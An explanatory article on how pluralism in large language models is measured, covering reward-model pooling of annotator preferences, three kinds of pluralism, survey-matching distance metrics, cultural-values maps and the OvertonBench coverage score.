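# Measuring pluralism in AI: how to tell whether AI systems and their developers reflect diverse values

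## What a measure of pluralism in AI has to specify

Pluralism in AI means giving due weight to the differing values and views that people hold. It matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a single model answers people who disagree about religion, politics and much of everyday life. A developer may claim that its model serves all of them, but checking this requires a measure. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several. Some compare a model's answers with opinion surveys, some ask people whether they find their own view in an answer, and some score developers on who can influence their decisions. These measures rest on different ideas of what pluralism is, so the same system can do well on one and badly on another.

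### How a model comes to favour some answers

A language model acquires its leanings in stages. It first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that when writers disagree on a question, this stage pushes a model towards giving each answer about as often as they did. Those writers are internet users rather than the general public, but the model keeps some of the variety in their answers.

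Developers then adjust the model with human feedback. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks, and then tune the language model to produce responses with the highest predicted reward. The method assumes that when annotators disagree, pooling their answers recovers a true signal.

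The pooling happens in the reward model, which gives every answer a single number. A widely used version, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards. The formula has no term for who made the comparison, so the fitted gap between the rewards is the same whether six in ten annotators always pick a and the other four always pick b, or every annotator picks a six times in ten.

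Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that, given unlimited data, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that annotators prefer an answer to the alternatives. Borda count is a voting rule that reflects what people prefer but not how much they have at stake. Their example is an imaginary college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. As a hypothetical case, suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit each from the other content, while the remaining 20% lose 10 units each by missing the grant. The average user is then 1.2 units worse off (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10). A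 rule that maximised average benefit would keep the grant information, but the fitted reward favours the other content because 80% of users prefer it.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) expects Borda count to dilute the strong preferences of large subgroups as well as those of minorities, because it favours consensus options. Work on actual reward models also suggests that disagreement gets lost. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that reward models favour one answer about as decisively when annotators split as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Tuning a language model against such rewards therefore does not encourage it to be more tentative on disputed questions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in a classifier of hateful and offensive posts, but that result covers one boundary in one dataset,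 and the paper only hypothesizes that it extends to RLHF.

Differences in values can also be lost earlier, because annotators can choose only from the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of users who write that they are struggling with a loss. Some would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that drafts the candidate replies writes only secular ones, the feedback will not show this difference. When the researchers drew sets of four replies from 21 models, on average only 15% of the sets included even one reply that an automated judge rated as leaning towards traditional values.

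Other influences besides human feedback also shape a model after the first stage of training. In January 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a constitution for its models and said that it uses the document at various stages of training, including to construct synthetic training data. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company also uses it to rank responses. A model's leanings may therefore come from the training text, the annotators or the company's principles, and a score for the finished model does not by itself show which.

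### Disagreement about values and disagreement about facts

Not every disagreement among annotators should be reflected in an answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists semantic ambiguity, subjective interpretation and value pluralism as sources of disagreement. Another source is error, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* notes that a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post. But some splits follow social lines, which random misreading is unlikely to explain. Davani and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Building AI for the pluralistic society*, report that Black annotators agreed with the majority label significantly less often than others did. They also cite a finding that South Asian women were 53% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as safe.

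The more difficult distinction for a measure of pluralism is between values and facts. Vehicle counts can largely settle whether closing a street to cars raises traffic on the next one. But two people with the same traffic data may still disagree about whether a quieter street is worth a longer journey for some residents. Sorensen and colleagues include a version of this distinction in their definitions. An answer is *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. It is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. A model should offer a range of answers where several are reasonable and none is established as correct. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the danger of false balance, which a model creates when it presents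 a settled fact as one opinion among several.

The definition's weak point is its appeal to popularity. Read literally, it would count a factual error as reasonable if enough people believed it. It allows further top-down restrictions, for example for safety, but someone then has to impose them and answer for the choice. In its constitution, Anthropic draws the line by consensus. It wants Claude to maintain factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics and to try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Not every difference in values has to be accommodated either. Davani and Prabhakaran note that some universal baseline values, such as human rights principles, may sometimes be desirable.

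### One question, three kinds of pluralism

Suppose a city asks its residents whether to expand car-free streets. Half want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses this hypothetical question and these percentages as an illustration. Suppose also that three chatbots answer residents who ask what the city should do. Model 1 always argues for broad expansion. Model 2 always sets out all three positions. Model 3 argues for one position at a time, and over many conversations its answers split 50/30/20.

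Which of these models is pluralistic depends on the definition, and Sorensen and colleagues offer three. *Overton pluralism* means a response presents all the reasonable views on a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) *Steerable pluralism* means a model faithfully adopts a stated perspective when a user asks for it. *Distributional pluralism* means a model gives each answer in the same proportion as a reference population, the group of people it is compared with.

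| Hypothetical model | Views covered by each answer | Match with the residents' 50/30/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: always argues for broad expansion | One of three | Poor (100/0/0) |
| Model 2: always sets out all three views | Three of three | Not defined, as it never picks a position |
| Model 3: one view at a time, in proportion | One of three | Exact |

Model 3 matches the public's distribution of opinions exactly, but each of its answers covers only one of the three views. Model 2 covers all three views but has no distribution of opinions to compare with the public's. The table omits steerability because the descriptions do not show how well any of the models would follow an instruction. To test this, an evaluator would have to add an instruction, such as the one Wu and Bodhwani suggest, to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, and then check whether the response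 explains and follows that priority coherently.

The conflict between Models 2 and 3 extends beyond this example. Sorensen and colleagues accept that Overton pluralism may be at odds with distributional pluralism and that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition. They assign the definitions to different uses. A researcher who wants to pilot a survey on a simulated population needs something like Model 3, while a resident looking for advice is probably better off with Model 2.

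### The choices behind a score

Anyone measuring pluralism in AI has to specify what to score, what counts as success, and whose views to use as the standard, and changing any of these choices can reverse the conclusion.

A measure can score a single answer, a set of answers or a developer. The 2024 paper's definition of Overton pluralism covers both a set of responses and a single response that synthesises the set. Model 3 passes if the set is scored, because a large enough sample of its answers contains all three views, but no resident reads that sample. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that the whole framework assumes users encounter the response set, when each user sees only part of it. Someone who asks Model 3 once has a one-in-five chance of hearing the case for no change, and someone who asks five separate times still has about a one-in-three chance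 of never hearing it (0.8 to the fifth power). Scoring the developer can give a different result again, since a company could build Model 2 without consulting anyone in the city. The AI Pluralism Index (AIPI) addresses that kind of omission by rating developers on participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability.

Naming a kind of pluralism does not define success precisely enough to measure it. For example, a version of Model 2 could list ten positions on car-free streets, including all three that people in the city hold and seven that nobody there holds. Its coverage would be complete, so Wu and Bodhwani ask for a separate check on validity, meaning whether people hold the positions listed. They also note that when an answer changes because the user names a group, it may have moved towards a stereotype of that group, so the change alone is weak evidence that steering worked. A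 wide spread of answers is not always good either, because a faithful model will show little spread where nearly everyone in the reference population agrees.

The choice of reference population determines what the score means. Using the people who commute into the city, or the inhabitants of one district, instead of the city's residents would give different percentages and therefore a different ideal model. A model can also match the whole population while being wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures reproduces the overall result of 50% but misses each group by 60 percentage points. Measuring narrower groups would expose the error, but each estimate would rest on fewer respondents. Wu and Bodhwani's proposed reporting standard therefore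 includes the objective, the population and how researchers sampled it, how they collected human and model responses, and the metric, with group sizes and uncertainty for any claim about subgroups.

### Positions beyond the three kinds

Several later proposals do not fit the 2024 scheme. One is even-handedness, which means treating opposing political sides with equal care, depth and willingness. It does not require a survey of how many people support each side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* divides political bias into five measurable axes: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering legitimate perspectives unequally, and political refusals. Only unequal coverage comes close to a failure of Overton pluralism. For example, a chatbot that writes a leaflet for supporters of car-free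 streets but declines to write one for opponents is not even-handed, even if it can list all three positions on request.

Variety is a separate concern. Zhang and colleagues look at how far answers differ across repeated samples and across models from different companies. If every chatbot in the city behaved like Model 1, residents would gain nothing by switching. Other proposals concern who had a say in development rather than the answers themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, on the company's written rules for model behaviour, mentions investment in public feedback mechanisms under the name "collective alignment".

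Finally, there are reasons to refuse to score pluralism at all, or at least to distrust a single score. Many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values hold that these values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for trading one off against another. Sorensen and colleagues concede that this view is incompatible with benchmarks built on such trade-offs, and with most of machine learning. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three kinds of pluralism under-specify how people organise, contest and act on values in society, though it does not reject evaluation. In the hypothetical city, the figure of 30% would count a shopkeeper, a bus driver and a wheelchair user as the same if they all favoured expansion with exemptions, even if they had different reasons and very unequal influence on the council.

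## Matching the opinions of a population

An opinion poll also combines people who give the same answer for different reasons into one percentage, but polling is still the usual way to find out what a large population thinks. Under distributional pluralism, a language model's answers should match poll results.

The case for this standard starts with the number of people a model can influence, since one adviser with unusual opinions affects few people, but a model that millions consult can repeat the same slant in every conversation. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, warn that a model that over-represents some opinions may promote a dominant worldview and make people's beliefs more alike. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* argues that regulators should treat commercial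 language models as high-risk systems because so many people use them, not necessarily because they are dangerous in themselves.

A developer cannot avoid taking a position by having its model decline to answer, because even a refusal conveys an opinion and can affect what the user believes (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*). If every response takes some position, the public's spread of opinion is an attractive default, because the developer does not have to decide which side is right. A developer that departs from it should explain why to its users. Evaluators can measure the departure by giving a model the questions from a public opinion survey and comparing its answers with the public's. Surveys suit this purpose because experts choose the topics and word the questions carefully, respondents pick from fixed options, and pollsters record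 who the respondents are.

### From a survey question to a distance

The comparison takes four steps.

1. Take a multiple-choice survey question and work out the share of people who chose each option. Pollsters usually give some respondents more weight than others, to correct for groups that the sample missed.
2. Give the model the same question with the options labelled A, B, C and so on. Record the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text, or ask many times and count the answers.
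3. Set refusals aside and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Compute the distance between the two distributions, then average over all the questions.

Researchers have more discretion in the second step than it seems. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating letter probabilities, counts of sampled answers and percentages stated in the model's output as interchangeable, because they are different quantities.

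Three formulas are common for the last step. In each, P(y) is the share of people who choose option y, and Q(y) is the model's probability for it. The simplest is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between options to make the two distributions identical. It runs from 0 to 1 and suits options with no natural order, such as political parties.

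Jensen–Shannon divergence also ignores order. It builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

This becomes infinite as soon as the model gives zero probability to an option that somebody chose. The Jensen–Shannon version avoids the problem by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

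JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. The two are easy to confuse, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which one they report and which logarithm base they use.

Many survey options do have an order, however. Santurkar and colleagues give the case of a question with options from "A great deal" to "Not at all", where every respondent picks "A great deal". A model that always picks "A fair amount" is closer to the public than a model that always picks "Not at all", but total variation distance is 1 for both. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance W, which is the least total cost of turning one distribution into the other. The cost of each move is the probability moved times the number of steps along the scale. With N options, the score for one question is:

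Score = 1 − W(P, Q) / (N − 1)

A perfect match scores 1. If the question has four options, the "A fair amount" model scores 0.67 and the "Not at all" model scores 0. Some answers do not fit on the scale, so Santurkar and colleagues compare refusals separately and place a hedging option that is listed last, such as "About the same", in the middle of the scale.

The question about car-free streets shows how much the choice of formula matters. The table compares the residents' 50/30/20 split with three chatbots that each give the same answer every time.

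| The chatbot always answers | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Expansion with exemptions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| No change | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Small distances and high scores mean a close match. For the first chatbot, half of the probability has to move to match the residents' opinions, so the total variation distance is 0.5. On the ordered scale, 0.3 moves one step and 0.2 moves two steps, which gives W = 0.7 and a score of 1 − 0.7/2 = 0.65. By the two distances, the chatbot that backs broad expansion is a closer match than the one that backs exemptions. The Wasserstein-based score is the same for both, because exemptions are a compromise never more than one step from what any resident wants. That result assumes that the three positions lie on a single scale, and a resident who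 needs an exemption to get to work may not see them that way.

A model can also be a small distance from a population's opinions while leaving one of them out. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers in the proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model's distribution is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A second model with the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has the same distance and keeps all three answers. Jensen–Shannon distance distinguishes the two models (0.24 for the first and 0.10 for the second), but the Wasserstein-based score does not (0.95 for both). Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting an overall distance and separately checking for credible answers that the model has dropped.

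The human survey results are uncertain as well. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and in a sample of 50 people the margin is about 14. A distance of 0.1 from a small group may therefore be sampling noise.

### Two benchmarks from 2023

Two research teams built large public datasets for this method in 2023. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It contains 1,498 questions on topics such as guns, privacy, health and personal relationships, with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 groups within it. The researchers used the Wasserstein-based score to test nine models from the developers OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

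None of the models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was. Most models differed from the general population about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. All nine models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported that almost none of the workers who supplied feedback for an earlier model were over 65. They do not claim that this explains the result, because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial systems.

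The models also differed in which groups' opinions they matched best. Those with no human-feedback training were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. But text-davinci-003, a later model with feedback training, matched liberals less well than the untuned model davinci did, and its match with people who call themselves very conservative was lower still. Davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with the very conservative, and text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661.

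The reason is that text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 0.99 of its probability to a single option, while liberals disagree with one another. When the researchers compared the model with a sharpened version of each group's opinions, in which nearly all the probability goes to the most common answer, it came close to liberals and moderates. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the most common answer would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well. However, its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

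OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running project on beliefs around the world. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over questions. They applied it to one Anthropic model, which was trained with feedback from mostly North American people, although some of the written principles used in its training encouraged it to consider non-US perspectives.

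The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. On this question, the model differed widely even from Americans, whose answers were among the closest to its own overall. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of feedback training and were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This weakens the case that feedback training in general caused the lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's models.

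### Where recent models fall on the map of world values

The models in these studies are now several generations old, but newer tests point in a similar direction. Several of them use the World Values Survey, and some show the results on a map of the world's cultures that places each society on two axes. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the map's method, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023).

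To compute the axes, researchers start with each country's average answers to a set of questions. An early version used ten indicators. They put the averages on a common scale and apply factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions along which many answers rise and fall together. The analysis gives each indicator a weight on each dimension. A country's position on an axis is then roughly a weighted sum:

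position = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

Here z is the country's standardised average on an indicator and w is that indicator's weight. In the ten-indicator version, two dimensions accounted for more than 70% of the differences between countries.

*The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* describes the map's two axes. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, parent–child ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less emphasis. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which prioritize environmental protection, equality and a say in decisions. To place a model on the map, an evaluator asks it the same questions and treats its answers as a country's averages. Tao and colleagues did this with five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and EurekAlert!'s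 *ChatGPT cultural values map* shows them beside 107 countries and territories.

The Economist ran a larger comparison in 2026, with 25 leading models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, almost all of them fell in the progressive and secular part of the map, some even further out than Sweden. They generally showed more support for civil rights, environmental protection and secular values than the average person in most of the countries compared. The notable exception was Talkie, a model trained only on texts published before 1931. Its answers were much more conservative, though still less traditional than the prevailing values in some Latin American and African countries. Talkie is a single unusual model, but its position supports the idea that the choice of training text strongly affects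 where a model lands.

A position beyond Sweden is less extreme than it sounds, because the map compares averages, which hide the spread of answers. For example, if 70% of a country's people give the secular answer to a yes-or-no question, and secular answers count as 1 and religious answers as 0, the country's average is 0.7. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 1.0 and appears more secular than the country, although most people there agree with it. If models concentrate on one answer, as text-davinci-003 did, some of their distance from Sweden may come from a lack of variety rather than unusual opinions. Comparing whole distributions instead of averages, as Sorensen and colleagues recommend, would show this lack of variety.

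*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral foundations, then compared their answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries. It reports that US values persist in the Chinese models. The Economist's results partly agree. According to Mediafax, it found that some Chinese models avoid or limit their answers on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and Tiananmen Square, but many still give progressive answers on same-sex marriage and gun control. An American developer's preferences therefore cannot fully explain the lean. MacAndrew's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026) reports that a Harvard team also found a model's answers to the World Values Survey were closest to the values of Western societies.

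A model's answers also depend on the language of the question, which complicates all of these results. Han and Liu, in *AI Bias*, asked versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model, so an evaluator who tests only in English may learn little about what a user in Taipei will see. But asking in another language does not necessarily bring a model's answers closer to those of the people who speak it. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Answers also depend to some extent on the wording of the question and the order of the options, which is a problem for every survey-based test.

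### Whether feedback training narrows the answers

In both 2023 studies, a model put nearly all of its probability on one option where people were divided. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained with feedback tend to spread their probability less evenly over multiple-choice options than models trained without it. Sorensen and colleagues, citing their own experiments and earlier work, argue that standard alignment methods might reduce distributional pluralism. The reward models described earlier are a plausible cause, because they favour one answer about as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree.

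Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, accept that a model's answers vary less after it is trained as a chat assistant, but dispute that much of value is lost. They compared Llama 2, an open model from Meta, before and after this training. They sampled five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and measured how many word stems the answers had in common. After training, the average overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.36 and the answers became about eleven times as long. On 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, the overlap rose from 0.11 to 0.34 and the answers became almost four times as long.

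To find out what the chat model's answers had lost, the researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to rate how fully they covered the content of the original model's answers, and how helpful those original answers were. The content that the chat model left out was usually of low quality. The researchers also sorted answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The original model mostly said yes or no, while the chat model said "both" much more often. Lake and colleagues conclude that training moves variety from the set of answers into each single answer, exchanging distributional pluralism for Overton pluralism. In the car-free streets example, training would make a model that argued for one position at a time, like Model 3, more like Model 2, which sets out all three.

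This largely reconciles their result with the survey findings. A survey question forces the model to pick one letter, even if it would discuss both sides in a longer answer. The lost variety reappears only in those longer answers, and it doesn't help a researcher who wants to simulate a population's answers. Some of the narrowing may not come from feedback. When Lake and colleagues left the original model unchanged and showed it a few examples of good answers, the overlap on controversial questions rose from 0.17 to 0.23.

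The evidence that nothing useful disappears is weaker. The main comparison concerns a small model from 2023, and helpfulness was rated by GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback. If that training left GPT-4 biased against some outlooks, it could have rated the loss of those outlooks as an improvement. The label "both" also does not show whether an answer treats each side well, or whether it should present two sides at all. One of the 434 questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and giving both views equal standing would be false balance.

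### Prejudice and error in the reference population

The main objection to matching a population is that populations are sometimes prejudiced or wrong. If 15% of people hold a racist belief, a perfectly matched model expresses it in 15% of its answers on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model will often produce harmful opinions if they are common. Santurkar and colleagues say that a model that perfectly represents human opinion may reproduce human biases.

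One defense of the approach, suggested by Sorensen and colleagues, is to limit the comparison to a window of reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism. If people split 60/30/10 and the last answer falls outside the window, the evaluator drops it and rescales the target to about 67/33. This deals with the worst cases, but it weakens the original argument for using surveys, because choosing the window means deciding which opinions are acceptable, and surveys were meant to spare the company that decision.

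The other reply is that measuring a system's distance from public opinion does not commit anyone to reducing it. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn against optimising for it indiscriminately. Durmus and colleagues make no definitive claim about the ideal level of representation. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. For example, a tool that estimates public opinion should preserve the distribution of opinions, while a tool for public deliberation may give more room to neglected arguments.

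This reply is more convincing, but it means that a good model need not match the public, as long as its developer can justify the differences. A developer can do that on questions where many people are prejudiced or mistaken about a fact. A difference is much harder to justify on the choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, where the Anthropic model almost never gave an answer that two in five Americans chose.

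## Covering the range of reasonable views in one answer

A developer could correct that model so that it chose the strong economy in 41% of its answers, which would match American opinion on the question. But each user would still see only one answer, and so only one side. Overton pluralism instead requires a single response to include all the reasonable views.

This standard most helps people with minority views. If 5% of people hold a view, a proportional model leaves it out of 19 answers in 20, and most users may never learn that anyone holds it. If every answer gives the view a sentence or two, other users read slightly more and can decide for themselves. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an answer can look neutral and still leave people out. For example, a model may discuss climate policy in terms of economic efficiency and never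 mention arguments about justice. A survey-based score would miss this because it depends only on which option the model picks.

The standard does not suit every question. In one of the 60 questions in OvertonBench, a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the user has lent a friend £100, has not been repaid and wants to raise it tactfully. That person probably wants a good way to put it rather than a survey of opinions about debts between friends. The case for the standard is strongest when the question is contested and the user is undecided.

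### Letting the holders of a view judge the answer

A test of Overton pluralism needs a list of the reasonable views on each question and a way to tell whether an answer includes them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues first tried to automate the check with natural language inference, a technique that tests whether one sentence follows from another, but it became unreliable on longer texts and on sentences that made several claims. OvertonBench instead has the same human participants supply the views and judge the answers.

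Fifteen of the questions come from an earlier study of political slant in language models and concern contested US political topics, such as gun control and health care. The other 45 come from PRISM, a dataset of questions from people around the world, and range from whether piracy is theft to whether children should look after their parents in old age. The researchers chose questions that ask for a judgement rather than a fact. After a pilot study with 100 people, they dropped political questions on which nearly everyone agreed.

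For the main study they recruited 1,208 people in the US through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and balanced the sample by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant received three questions, which works out at about 60 people per question. For each question, the participant had to:

1. write their own opinion in 75 to 300 characters;
2. read answers from eight models in random order, and rate how far each one represented their perspective, from 1 ("Not at all represented") to 5 ("Fully represented");
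3. vote "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten opinions that other participants had written.

The votes determine what counts as a distinct view. An algorithm based on Polis, a system for large public consultations, groups people who voted similarly. It codes each vote as 1, −1 or 0 and compares two people only on statements both voted on. It starts a new group when someone is too far from the existing ones and merges groups that are very similar, so the number of views varies by question. The researchers tried many settings and, for each question, kept the one that separated the groups most cleanly. The political questions produced an average of 9.6 groups each, and the PRISM questions 7.1.

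With this method, neither the researchers nor a language model has to decide which opinions amount to the same view. The groups are also fairly cohesive. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from outside it.

A view counts as covered when the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4. This is stricter than the paper's formal definition, which requires only that a majority of them feel represented. If three of five holders rate an answer 5 and the other two rate it 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4, so the view does not count.

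### From ratings to an OvertonScore

Let W(x) be the set of views on question x. For each view y in that set, let c(y) be 1 if the answer from model M covers the view and 0 if it does not. Coverage is the share of views that the answer covers:

Coverage(M, x) = Σ c(y) / |W(x)|

The sum runs over all the views, and |W(x)| is the number of them. The OvertonScore is the average over all n questions:

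OvertonScore(M) = (1/n) Σ Coverage(M, xᵢ)

A model that covered every view on every question would score 1. These formulas treat all views equally, however few people hold them. A weighted variant counts each view by p(y), the share of participants who hold it, and averages the result over the questions in the same way:

Weighted coverage(M, x) = Σ p(y) c(y)

Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the difference between coverage and weighted coverage with a question on whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Participants' votes produced six views, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them. One, held by about 61% of participants, was that gun laws should be stricter to reduce violence. The other, held by about 5%, accepted regulation but affirmed Second Amendment rights. The model's coverage is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted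 coverage is 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. The other seven models covered none of the six views and scored 0 on both measures.

The unweighted variant ignores how many people hold each view. On climate policy, o4-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each covered one view out of four, so both had an unweighted coverage of 0.25. But o4-mini covered the view in favour of regulation, which about 80% of participants held, while Llama 4 Maverick covered the view that regulation should be balanced against the economy, which only 5% held. The weighted variant separates the two models, but it can obscure the neglect of minority views. On gun control, it would give 0.61 to an answer that satisfied only the majority, although the main argument for Overton pluralism is that minorities should get a hearing too.

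### What the eight models scored

The table gives each model's results, statistically adjusted for question difficulty. The last three rows are reference points the researchers calculated.

| Model or reference point | OvertonScore | Weighted OvertonScore |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3-70B (Meta) | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.397 | 0.492 |
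| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3-27B (Google) | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| Best answer of any model for each view | 0.687 | 0.768 |
| One view covered per question | 0.169 | – |
| Only the largest view covered | – | 0.524 |

Scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, according to the paper's abstract, so a typical answer satisfied the holders of about two views in five. The differences between models are small. On the unweighted score, only Gemma 3-27B differed from the average by more than chance would easily explain, so the ranking of the others means little. The ranking also changes with the topic. o4-mini did best on the political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the rest.

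If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models' answers satisfies its holders, the score rises considerably, to 0.69. The models miss different views, so a user who consulted several would see more views than a user who relied on one. Even so, about three in ten views were not covered by any model.

In the weighted results, answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored below that. Models evidently often fail to satisfy the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average rating of 4 harder to reach. Across all models and questions, larger groups tended to give higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.25.

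All eight models date from April 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark's website still listed only eight in 2026. For three models released later in 2025, the paper reports only scores from an LLM judge, a language model that predicts how the participants would have rated each answer. On the 15 political questions, the predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro.

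### Reading a score of 0.4

Very few people hold many of the views that models miss, so the results don't show that models leave out three-fifths of public opinion. Each question had about 60 participants and nearly eight views. The largest view included 52% of participants on average, which leaves only about four people for each of the others, and some views have just one. On a question about Russia, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight views, but only 6.8% of participants, or about four people, held those four. When a view has so few holders, a single rating can decide whether it counts as covered. One participant may represent millions of Americans who think alike or may just have voted in an unusual way, and a sample of 60 is too small to show which.

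The ratings may also measure something other than inclusion. Participants rated how far an answer represented their perspective. If an answer sets out both sides of the gun debate at equal length, a supporter of stricter laws may feel only partly represented and give it a 3. If supporters of the other side do the same, the answer counts as covering neither view, even though it includes both. That could be why seven models scored 0 on gun control, since at least one of them very likely mentioned reducing violence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of style, such as length and hedging, to future research. Until someone separates these effects from inclusion, a low score is weak evidence that a view was missing.

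A score of 1.0 is also an unrealistic target for some questions. Participants' votes on the firing of government workers produced 19 views, and an answer that fully represented them all would be too long for most people to read. A fairer target would be the coverage that people achieve. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes work by Majer and colleagues, who extract perspectives from book reviews and compare a model's coverage with that of an equally large sample of reviews by people. A similar comparison for OvertonBench would show how much of the gap a good human writer could close in the same number of words.

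### Views from crowd discussions

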